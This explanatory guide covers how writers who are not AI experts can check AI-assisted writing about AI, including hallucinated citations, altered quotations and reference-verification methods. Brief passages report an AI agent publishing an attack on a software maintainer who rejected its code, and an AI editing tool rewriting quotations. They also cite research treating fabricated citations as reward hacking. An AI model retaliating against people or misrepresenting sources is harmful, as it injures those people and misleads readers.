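# Checking AI-Assisted Writing About AI When the Writer Is Not an Expert

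## What has to be checked, and why it costs an outsider more

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. People now use them to research, draft and edit nonfiction, including books, policy reports and newspaper commentary about AI itself. Some of these writers are domain outsiders, who have no training or work experience in AI but may be experts in other fields. The text an LLM produces can contain hallucinations, which are false content presented as fact, and these read as fluently as the true parts. Someone has to check the claims, quotations and sources in the finished text. The verification burden is the time, money and expertise this takes, together with the question of who supplies them.

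### How an LLM produces a reference to nothing

An LLM generates text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picking one and adding it to the text so far. The probabilities come from pretraining, when developers adjust the model until it predicts the text it learns from, called its training corpus. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. Generating text this way doesn't involve checking a library catalogue. Once an author, a year and half a title are on the page, some continuation is more probable than the rest, so the model can complete a perfectly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

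In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, with journal, volume and page numbers, but no such article exists. Two of the surnames come from one real study, the start of the title comes from another, and the journal is real. This is a chimeric reference, a fabricated citation assembled partly from details of real publications. It passes a casual check because searching for any one of those details turns something up.

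Niimi then had GPT-4.1, without web search, list five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, and he checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 17 matched no known paper, and the other 68 cited real papers but contained errors. Even the reference for a 2020 paper with more than 12,000 citations had the wrong year, journal and page numbers. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. The model mostly made up references for papers with up to about 90 citations, and nearly reproduced them from memory for papers with more than roughly 1,250. The prompt allowed blank fields but no explanations, which probably raised the error rate. Published error rates depend heavily on such choices. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that 18% to 95% of references are wholly fictitious, depending on the model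 and how researchers phrased the request.

Part of the cause is statistical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. No general rule leads to such a title, so a model that has rarely or never met it cannot work it out. The researchers turn this into a bound. They use a language model as a sorter, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They test the sorter on an even mix of true statements and plausible errors, and prove that

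error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (sorter's misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ is a calibration term that they argue is small after pretraining. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern separates the right date from the others. A related result is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training corpus appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The page numbers of an obscure paper are much the same kind of fact, which fits what Niimi measured.

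Post-training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors on how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that expresses uncertainty.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, on by default, that leads it to reply that it has too little information. A familiar name switches the circuit off. Sometimes only the person's name is familiar, and the model then makes something up. This account is partial, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. But it may help explain why fabricated references often join real authors to invented titles, a pattern that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) takes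 from earlier studies.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Those signals do not reach the user on their own.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval means an AI system looks up documents while it answers, instead of relying on what it learned in training. All the major providers now offer it. Retrieval lets a model copy a title from a real page instead of making one up, but the model may still make up the web address.

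*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, so they had probably never existed. The rate was higher for "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, than for models with simple search (10.7% against 4.8%). Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, so that comparison depends heavily on one product. OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%.

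A working link is also weak evidence that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) found that with the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of the cited facts agreed with the source. Factual accuracy fell with more searching, by about 42% on average as two leading models went from 2 tool calls to 150. With retrieval, much of the problem therefore shifts from fabricated citations to unsupported ones, where the source is real but does not say what the text claims.

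### Five checks on one sentence

Take a sentence that an LLM might put into a book about AI:

> Because language models choose one word at a time, they "cannot plan ahead" (Halvorsen and Okoye, 2023).

The sentence, the two authors and their paper are made up. Someone checking the sentence in a draft would have to verify five separate things.

1. The source exists. The checker looks for the paper in a catalogue and compares its title, authors, year and journal with the reference. This takes no knowledge of AI, and software can do part of it. The link checker that Rao and colleagues released is 83 lines of code.

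2. The quotation is exact. Now the checker needs the paper itself, possibly from behind a paywall, and has to know that a preprint and the published version can differ. If Halvorsen and Okoye wrote "cannot reliably plan ahead", the quotation is wrong.

3. The source supports the claim. Suppose the authors gave three models a set of block-stacking puzzles and reported that all three failed, without saying why. Then the "because" came from the writer or the LLM, and the citation is unsupported. To see this the checker has to read the methods and results and follow them.

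4. The claim is still current. A paper from 2023 cannot show what researchers found later. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, completing a rhyming couplet, settled on the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit". A flat "cannot" no longer holds, but a checker who does not follow the field has no particular reason to go looking for rhymes.

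5. The claim is technically right. The sentence was a bad inference even in 2023. Kalai and colleagues remark, in discussing hallucination, that from a statistical point of view word-by-word output means no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. The order in which words come out does not settle what the system computed beforehand. The checker must also decide whether choosing a rhyme is the same ability as solving a block puzzle. If it is not, Anthropic's result refutes the general claim and leaves the puzzle result standing. That takes someone who knows how these systems work and what such tests measure.

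The checks are listed in order of increasing knowledge required, which is not always the order of time required. A quotation from an out-of-print book can take longer to confirm than anything else on the page. Text that passes one check may still fail the next, since a true claim can carry a fabricated citation and an accurate quotation can be out of date. An AI researcher will often start at the bottom of the list, noticing that a sentence is wrong before looking at the reference. An outsider has to start at the top, and may stop when searching catalogues and the web no longer helps.

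### Why checking costs more than writing

An LLM can produce the invented sentence in moments. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that AI undermines the ordinary defences against bad work by making plausible papers easier to produce without making checking easier to the same degree. Such papers used to require expertise, labour and time, which acted as a rough filter. Ma is writing about science, but the reasoning also applies to a policy report or a book.

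Ma describes verification as identifying the central claims, finding the evidence for each, and recovering the assumptions, including unstated ones. The verifier then tests whether the evidence supports the claims, judges whether the methods suit the question, and keeps track of limitations and contradictions. A reviewer can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty or significance from the abstract and a sense of the field. Checking validity, or whether the claims hold, usually takes the most work.

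Prose makes an argument harder to check. An author has in mind something like a network of claims that rest on evidence and on one another, but writing puts them in a sequence of sentences, and a checker has to rebuild the network. In the sentence about planning, the word "because" stands for a causal argument that a checker must reconstruct before testing it. With an AI-written draft, there may be no argument to reconstruct, because, as Ma observes, the author may have skipped working one out and let the system produce the prose.

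An author works out the structure of an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to check it separately. If the writer of a report doesn't check its references and a hundred officials rely on it, each official is left to check them all, and few are likely to do it. Mathematics partly avoids this problem with proof checkers such as Lean, which test by machine whether each step follows. Ma notes that research in general has no such test.

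Ma doubts that using better AI to check the writing will be enough, for two reasons. Careless or dishonest writers can keep using worse systems as long as plausible text earns rewards. Better generators also let one person produce many more documents, which even a better verifier still has to check one at a time.

The argument is more convincing for some checks than for others. Checking that a link works now takes little effort. When Rao and colleagues gave three models their link checker, dead addresses fell below 1%. No equivalent tool checks whether a stated reason supports its conclusion. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint", a map of claims and evidence, beside the paper. Ma says it has not yet been fully tested whether this makes checking easier. It would also put the extra work on the author, and an author who is an outsider may not be able to draw the map.

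### The outsider's position

AI researchers already have much of the knowledge that the later checks require. An outsider has to acquire it or rely on someone who has it. Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layman can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, provided he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. He may never be competent to do the inquiry himself, and he may be unable to assess the expert's evidence or even understand it. He can check one expert by consulting others, but Hardwig points out that this only extends his reliance on experts.

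Hardwig calls most footnotes that cite references "appeals to authority", and he insists that a chain of such appeals must end with someone who has the evidence. A fabricated citation doesn't lead to any such person. The LLM can't take that person's place, because a layman has reason to trust an expert only because the expert has carried out the inquiry, and a model that makes up a reference hasn't carried out any.

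Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. So an AI researcher is also a layman in large parts of AI, but is better placed to know whom to ask.

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, looks at experts who pass judgment in fields other than their own. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. For Ballantyne, expertise requires enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and he cites psychological research suggesting that skills transfer poorly between distant subjects. Trespassers also tend not to notice when they judge badly, because recognising a correct judgment takes the same knowledge as making one. An outsider reading an LLM's paragraph about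 planning likewise lacks the knowledge to notice if something is wrong with it. Ballantyne sets aside people with no special expertise in any field, but "domain outsider" here covers them as well as the law professor.

Outsiders still have good reasons to write about AI. Whether chatbots help pupils learn and how courts should treat machine-written evidence are what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. A teacher or a judge has some of the knowledge that an AI researcher lacks, and a researcher who answers alone is trespassing too. Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noahpinion's reply to him, objects to who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That complaint has some force here, because many of the people who know AI best work for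 the companies that sell it. The accounts of hallucination above come largely from staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwig allows a layman not to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, and an outsider can write about AI without such an interest.

Independence does not supply the missing evidence, however. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers recognise, but only if they also have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne's advice is to investigate freely, hold back from confident opinions, and never trespass alone, because a colleague from the other field can test the answer. He admits that the trespasser may be unable to tell whether that colleague represents the field. To check the planning sentence, then, an outsider needs some of an AI researcher's time to settle whether the claim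 is current and technically right, and perhaps some of a second researcher's time to vouch for the first.

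## Controlling what AI changes in books and journalism about AI

A writer needs no training in AI to confirm that a quotation is exact, only the source and some time. But several works about AI published in 2025 and 2026 contained quotations that nobody had said or references that nobody could trace, even after editors or publishers had handled them. One author says that an AI tool altered quotations during editing. If so, a quotation can become wrong after it has been checked, and a writer has to control what the tool changes as well as what it supplies.

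### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum is a media entrepreneur who runs the Sustainable Media Center, a nonprofit in New York. He began *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* as a graduate student, before ChatGPT existed, and worked on it for about four years. An imprint of BenBella Books published it in May 2026, with a foreword by the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. A critic for the review magazine Kirkus called it "brisk, conversational", as Schaub later noted in the magazine.

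In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) gives the fullest account of how he used AI. He says that he used it to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that he wrote the book himself. He had disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgments, but readers could not tell from this which passages to distrust. According to AI Directory's summary of his interview with the technology site Ars Technica, chatbots also suggested people and papers to look up. He marked the notes that came from AI, and a fact-checker and copy editors then went through them. It is unclear from this secondhand summary whether the fact-checker went back to the original sources or worked from the notes.

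Human editing took 15 months. Rosenbaum counts five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and says editors and proofreaders challenged the book's citations, which now number more than 400. Some 30 people worked on the book, according to *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the notes to a podcast interview. They caught the obvious AI errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, false DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) and quotations with no source, but missed some of the errors that read cleanly. An editor who reads for sense and style has no reason to question a fluent quotation with a plausible name attached.

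False quotations could get in during research or editing. During research, a chatbot could supply one even to a wary user. Lasica (2026), who interviewed Rosenbaum shortly before publication, described him in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* as using AI daily "but with a journalist's skeptical eye". During editing, Rosenbaum writes, the AI "fixed" some quotations because it "felt it knew better". A simpler explanation is that an LLM asked to polish a passage generates new text for it, and nothing in that process reliably keeps the quoted words unchanged.

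Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the New York Times, first asked Rosenbaum for a citation for a quotation that the book attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The newspaper also asked several of the people quoted whether the words were theirs. *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper's reporters reviewed.

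The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she had never said the words the book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* were not in it and were wrong about emotions. The quotation from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was real, but it came from a 2023 radio interview, not her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. The first half of a quotation from Lee McIntyre, who writes about the "post-truth" world, was accurate, but the second half was not his wording.

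McIntyre also called the ideas in the flagged quotations "concordant with my work". Such errors survive partly because a sentence based on what someone usually argues will sound right to people who know that person's work. McIntyre himself could only say that, to his knowledge, he had never used the phrase. Asking the speaker is therefore a weaker check than finding the words in the source. It could also have missed the Broussard error if she had recognised her own words and approved them.

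Rosenbaum's count of the errors grew. On 18 May he acknowledged "a handful". In reader comments below Techdirt's *AI Fabricated Quotes In A Book About AI Undermining Truth*, someone posting under his name reported 380 citations and 4 mistakes. By October he was reporting 26 quotations that failed verification, while Harbinger's notes from November give about 20 fabricated ones. The last two figures may count different things, since a genuine quotation with the wrong source fails verification without being fabricated. None of these figures gives an error rate. A citation may support a paraphrase or a statistic, and one source may supply several quotations, so comparing mistakes in quotations with the number of citations, as the Techdirt comment did, makes the book look more accurate than anyone has shown it to be.

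Rosenbaum took responsibility, paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition, for which he confirmed a new quotation with Swisher by text message. He still uses AI. Landymore, in *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit*, quotes him as saying that the double-checking had worked "incredibly effectively, but not a hundred percent". He now advises writers to open every link a chatbot supplies and confirm that the exact words are on the page. This is good advice, but he made a related mistake in his essay about the affair. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the answer as a quotation. ChatGPT may well have produced those words, but they are not evidence of the company's position.

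### Who checks, and what it costs

The process Rosenbaum describes is mostly editing, and fact-checking is a separate job. *Brooke Borel—The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking, Second Edition* describes how publications organise it. In the magazine model, someone independent of the writer checks the piece. In the newspaper model, the journalist is mainly responsible for verification. Some outlets use the magazine model for long, complex or legally sensitive pieces and the quicker newspaper model for breaking news.

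Book authors are usually responsible for checking their own facts, as Bob on Books explains in its review of Borel's *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking, Second Edition*. A publisher's name on the cover often doesn't mean that anyone there checked the book. Some authors hire a fact-checker. Borel recommends this and thinks it is better for a third party to do the checking whenever possible.

A magazine checker reads the piece, identifies its sources and marks every fact in it. The checker then decides which facts need the most attention, tracks and documents the work, does the reporting needed to confirm the facts, and checks each new version. Checking new versions is easy to drop from a tight schedule, but it matters more when an AI tool can rewrite a chapter in seconds, because a checker's approval covers only the version they checked.

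Few authors buy a complete fact-check because ordinary prose is full of facts, which makes checking them all expensive. Borel's guide includes an exercise in which readers mark everything that needs checking in an article of roughly 400 words. The answer key lists 129 items, or about one for every three words. A 70,000-word book that dense would contain about 22,600 items. At two minutes each, checking them would take some 750 hours and cost around $37,500 at an assumed freelance fee of $50 an hour. A real quote would probably be lower, because a practice text may be unusually dense and one source can settle many items at once.

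Checking only the quotations is much cheaper. If the same book had 300 quotations and each took ten minutes to trace and compare, the job would take 50 hours and cost $2,500. This is probably the first check an outsider on a small budget should pay for, because the freelancer needs no knowledge of AI to do it and a false quotation also harms the person it misquotes.

### An AI reporter misquotes a blog

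In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent. The account then published an attack on him. On 13 February Ars Technica ran a story about the episode by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. The story included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had not written. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica had not contacted him.

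Ars Technica withdrew the story, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a note about it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces the note at length. Fisher wrote that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". He apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. 404 Media reports that Ars Technica removed the story the same Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, the day of Fisher's note.

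Edwards took full responsibility. Harrison Dupré quotes his account in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He said he was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to extract verbatim passages for his outline. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words instead of exact quotations. He said that he and Orland had written the article's text themselves. Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI scrapers, had guessed that a chatbot failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations. The block might also explain why the first tool failed, but that is speculation. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

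Edwards covered AI for a living, and his employer had been publishing warnings about overreliance on it for years. His expertise could have helped him spot a technical mistake, but the quoted sentences contained no obvious one. One was a prediction that the line between human intent and machine output would become harder to trace, which Shambaugh could easily have written. The only way to find out that he hadn't was to check the blog, and searching it for any phrase from the quotation would have taken about a minute.

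The outlet's AI policy did not prevent the error either. It bars AI-generated material unless the article labels it and presents it for demonstration, but a writer can follow that rule only if he knows the material is AI-generated, and Edwards thought he had Shambaugh's own words. Orland shared the byline, but that did not provide a second check, since Edwards said Orland had no role in the error.

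Other newsrooms have made similar mistakes. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of them in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the New York Times. Landymore notes that the Times, like Ars Technica, printed quotations that were not the speaker's exact words.

### Two academic books from Springer Nature

Two books from the academic publisher Springer Nature had faulty references. One was *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*. After a tip from a reader, reporters at Retraction Watch, a site that covers withdrawn research, found that a dozen of the book's references were to works that did not exist. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* reports that the publisher then investigated and could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Springer Nature retracted the whole book, saying that it and the series editor no longer had confidence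 in the book's reliability. The retraction notice does not attribute the problem to AI, though Retraction Watch calls such references a hallmark of LLM text.

*Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI* is a collection with different authors for each chapter. It came out in June 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1309*, and sold for £125. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac ran two chapters through BibCheck, a tool for finding fabricated references, for a report in The Times of London, *Publisher under fire after ‘fake’ citations found in AI ethics guide* (2025). At least 11 of the 21 references in the first chapter matched no known paper, and 8 of the 11 in the fourth matched none. One cited a "Harvard AI Journal", which Harvard Business Review says does not exist.

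A second researcher, Nathan Camp, reviewed the book separately and found erroneous and invented references, some apparently combined from parts of different references. He said it was hard to be certain that AI had produced them, but they were "erroneous at best, likely fabricated". Springer Nature said its integrity team was investigating and that a small number of problems may get past its checks.

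Another six chapters appeared to be accurate, so anyone who checked the references in only one of those would have had no reason to doubt the rest of the book. The editor of a collection therefore has to check at least some of each author's references. The four editors of this book could have exposed the worst of the problem by searching for the Harvard journal.

### A log and a locked file

A writer can guard against most of these failures with a text editor and a spreadsheet. The method has four parts, and their order matters.

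The writer first keeps a log of every use of AI on the project. Each entry gives the date, the tool, what the writer supplied and asked for, and where the result went. An entry might read "14 March, ChatGPT, asked to tighten pages 112 to 118, pasted result over the old text". The writer also keeps the earlier version of the text. Rosenbaum's marked notes served part of this purpose, but they covered only research. A log that also covers editing shows which pages a tool could have changed.

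The writer next makes a file of quotations, copying the words directly from the original article, book, recording or transcript and adding the speaker, the source, the page or time stamp, and a sentence or two of context. A chatbot may suggest where to look, but its output never goes into the file. The writer then sets the file to read-only and gives no AI tool permission to change it. If the writer cannot find the original, the quotation stays out of the book.

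Before giving a chapter to an AI tool, the writer can also replace each quotation with a code such as QUOTE-41, then restore the words from the file afterwards. This prevents the tool from rewording the quotations. The tool may still lose a code or move one to the wrong speaker, so the comparison that follows is still necessary.

When the text is finished, the writer compares every quotation with the file. A simple script can pull out each passage between quotation marks and search the file for the same characters, ignoring differences such as curly and straight marks. Where the writer has cut words with an ellipsis, the script searches for the pieces separately. A person checks anything without a match. Suppose the file has "cannot reliably plan ahead", from the invented Halvorsen and Okoye paper in the planning example. If an AI edit drops "reliably", the phrase still reads well, but the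 script finds no match for it. A person still has to check each quotation's speaker and source against its entry in the file, and read what each ellipsis removed, because the remaining pieces can match even if the cut words included a "not".

The comparison has to come after the last AI edit. If anyone later uses an AI tool to shorten a paragraph or fix the grammar, that person logs the edit and runs the comparison again. This applies to the publisher's staff too, who may use such tools without telling the author. The final comparison should use the page proofs, since those are what readers will get.

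The table sets each part of the method against the known failures.

| Failure | Log | Locked file | Comparison with the file | Repeat after the last AI edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation (Barrett) | Shows where it came from | Keeps it out, since the book has no such passage to copy | Catches it if it went straight into the draft | Needed only if it arrived during editing |
| Real opening, false ending (McIntyre) | Shows which tool handled it | Holds only the real part | Flags the ending | Catches an ending added late |
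| Real words, wrong source (Broussard) | May show where the mix-up began | Records the radio interview | Catches it only if someone compares sources too | Catches a late change of source |
| Quotation altered during editing (Rosenbaum) | Identifies the pages at risk | Preserves the original | Misses it if run too early | Catches it |
| Paraphrase in place of a quotation (Ars Technica) | Shows that ChatGPT handled the passage | Keeps it out if the writer copies from the blog | Flags it if the file is sound | Adds nothing |
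| Untraceable references (Springer Nature) | May show that a chatbot supplied them | Misses them unless it also covers references | Flags them if it does | Catches references added late |

This test favors the method, because the steps came from the same cases. It can't show how often a writer would follow them at the end of a long project or while sick with a fever. The method can also miss an error that is already in the quotation file. In the Ars Technica case, Edwards was trying to build something like a quotation file, and he used AI to fill it. If he had locked that file with the paraphrase inside, his article would have matched it exactly. A second person should therefore choose some entries without the writer's help and compare them with the original sources. Borel's preference for a third party is especially relevant here, because the writer already believes that the entries are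 right.

To avoid reference problems like those in the Springer Nature books, the writer can also keep a matching file of references, entering a work only after opening it and copying the title, authors and year from the work itself. That would have kept the "Harvard AI Journal" out. It would not have stopped an author who didn't care whether the references were real, and nothing public shows how careful the Springer Nature authors were. A publisher could ask for the file along with the manuscript and check part of it, which is far less work than tracing the references without it.

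The file protects only words inside quotation marks. Elsewhere, an AI edit can turn "may" into "does", drop the date from a test result, or change "three models" to "models". Word processors can compare the versions from before and after the edit and show every such change, and the writer can use the log to find which versions to compare. The writer can restore a dropped date without knowing anything about AI. Deciding whether a smoother sentence still means the same thing can take more knowledge, and a non-expert who isn't sure should restore the old wording.

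## Checking that a cited source exists

A writer who opens each work before adding it to the reference file has already done most of this check. But most drafts include some references that the writer hasn't opened, taken from a chatbot, a co-author or another paper's bibliography, and someone has to check that those works exist. Clicking on the links is not enough, because a false reference can include a link that works.

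### The procedure

Most references to research papers include an identifier, usually a DOI. Many AI papers also have a number from arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) used identifiers and database searches to check 9,281 references from 50 survey papers about LLMs. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) checked 176 references by hand. A writer can combine these methods into five steps.

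1. Resolve the identifier. The checker enters the DOI or arXiv number on the official lookup page and sees what opens. A code that leads nowhere is a warning, but it doesn't prove fabrication. The ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing papers, displays some codes beginning with 10.5555 as DOIs although nobody has registered them, so they never resolve.

2. Compare the registered title and authors with the cited ones. A code that works may belong to something else. Linardon and colleagues found 33 fabricated references with DOIs, and 21 of those DOIs opened unrelated articles. The comparison has to cover every listed author, not just the first.

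3. Search for the title in several databases. This step is for references with no identifier, or with one that fails or leads elsewhere. Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar are free to search, and none of them covers everything. Linardon and colleagues also searched by author list, repeated the searches in PubMed and the library catalogue WorldCat, and finally looked through the journal issue in which the article should have appeared.

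4. Open the work. Database records contain mistakes of their own. One survey in İlter's sample credits a Nature feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A.", apparently because automatically collected data had picked up the name of the illustrator, Pawel Jońca.

5. Record the result, and keep "not found" apart from "could not check". The first means that every search ran and none turned up the work, as would happen with the invented Halvorsen and Okoye paper. The second means that a search failed, a site refused access, or the entry held too little text to search for.

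A web address that a program can't confirm may still be real. Rao and colleagues could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses that three models supplied, because of timeouts, paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When they tried 600 of these addresses in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so a writer who deleted every citation a program couldn't confirm would mostly be deleting citations to real pages.

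A "not found" result doesn't prove fabrication either. Of the 326 references İlter reviewed individually, 19 were real works missing from the databases. Another 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar material. Databases often omit such material, but writing about AI relies heavily on it. The sensible next step is to ask whoever supplied the reference for a copy. If nobody can produce one, the reference has to be removed, along with any claim that rests on it alone.

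A careless reference may still point to a real source. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably false details and repeated manual searches find no matching record. That is a fair standard to meet before accusing anyone of making up a source, and a missing author or conference name doesn't meet it.

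### A correct number with invented authors

Self-Refine is a method in which an LLM criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. Madaan and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. One of the surveys that İlter checked cites their paper with the correct arXiv number, but with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

This entry passes a check of its number alone, because the lookup ignores the names beside it. The checker sees a paper called Self-Refine, on the right subject, and moves on. A wrong number would have prompted a second look. The title is little help in spotting the error, because researchers sometimes rename a preprint between versions. (İlter's program compared both the first and the latest title for this reason.) The error is in the author line, where the page lists Madaan and the real co-authors but the survey lists people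 who did not write the paper.

İlter found 13 fabricated references, or 0.14% of those that could be checked. This figure replaces the 17% in an earlier version, which mostly counted real references that the software had misread. Nine of the 13, including the Self-Refine entry, were chimeric references, which mix real and invented details.

These citations mix real and false details in different ways. The entry for REPE, a language-understanding method, has the real acronym but the wrong authors, title and conference, and its DOI begins the way that wrong conference's DOIs do. The entry for a benchmark called CodeMixBench has the right arXiv number but adds two authors, who are also listed on another paper that İlter could not trace. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors and an impossible page number. İlter points out that some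 of these errors could come from an author working from memory or a faulty reference manager rather than an LLM, though the recurring invented names make that less likely.

Software is poor at catching these errors. İlter's program compared authors automatically but flagged only two of the nine. For five, the altered title no longer led to the real work, so the program had no real authors to compare. It classified the other two as having the same authors and a new title. A program can make this mistake if it only checks that the real surnames appear in the citation, because it then misses any names added to them.

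The program also compared authors only for references that had already failed an earlier test. An entry with the exact title, the right number and false co-authors would have passed as verified, so the 0.14% may be too low. Models often produce that combination. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,478 generated references that named a real paper with a working identifier. Only 51.7% had the right authors, and the rest typically listed the real first author followed by invented co-authors.

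### How often models invent references

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 references from 84 short papers. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. People still quote these figures, but the models are long out of date.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026) tested ten newer, mostly small or mid-range models from seven developers, all without web search. The prompts asked for at least eight papers on topics in four fields and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. Software then compared the 69,557 references with three databases. The share it classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

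AI was the safest of the four fields, at 26.6%, and structural engineering the worst, at 50.1%. But a writer on AI usually needs recent work, and requests for recent work produced a rate of 74.1%, against 55.0% for classic papers. Both rates are above the overall average of 42%, probably because that average includes prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from.

The scoring affects these rates in both directions. A reference could earn 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and it counted as real if it scored at least 80. A reference with an exact title and the right year therefore passed even if every author was wrong. The software also classed many real papers with garbled details as hallucinated. In a sample of 75 references that had narrowly missed the threshold, 71 were real. With a looser threshold, the range falls to between 9.3% and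 23.8%.

The same audit suggests a simple way to sort references, by how often models produce the same title. Titles that only one model produced matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more. Asking one model the same question three times also helped. Titles that appeared once were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice. Models tend to reproduce well-known papers consistently, while the titles they invent change from one attempt to the next.

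Agreement between models does not replace the five steps. About one in 23 titles that three models agreed on still had no match. The method also favours famous papers, since a real but obscure paper is likely to come from only one model and look suspicious. Two models from the same developer are not independent checks, and agreement on a title does not confirm who wrote the paper.

Familiarity also matters within a single field. In June 2025 Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders. It fabricated 35 of 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression, which has a huge literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. It was 46% for a specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating. Six reviews from one model are a small sample, but the pattern fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1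 did better on heavily cited papers. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated in neurocritical care, another narrow specialty.

Asking a chatbot for sources can raise the risk that it invents them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of openly downloadable models on 900 questions in law, science and medicine. Some versions had only pretraining, and others also had post-training. Adding a request for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models. The effect was 47.8 percentage points larger than in the models with only pretraining, and a request for a longer answer did not explain it. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, but a writer who finishes a paragraph and then asks a chatbot to add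 references is making the same kind of request. It is safer to find the source first and write the sentence from it.

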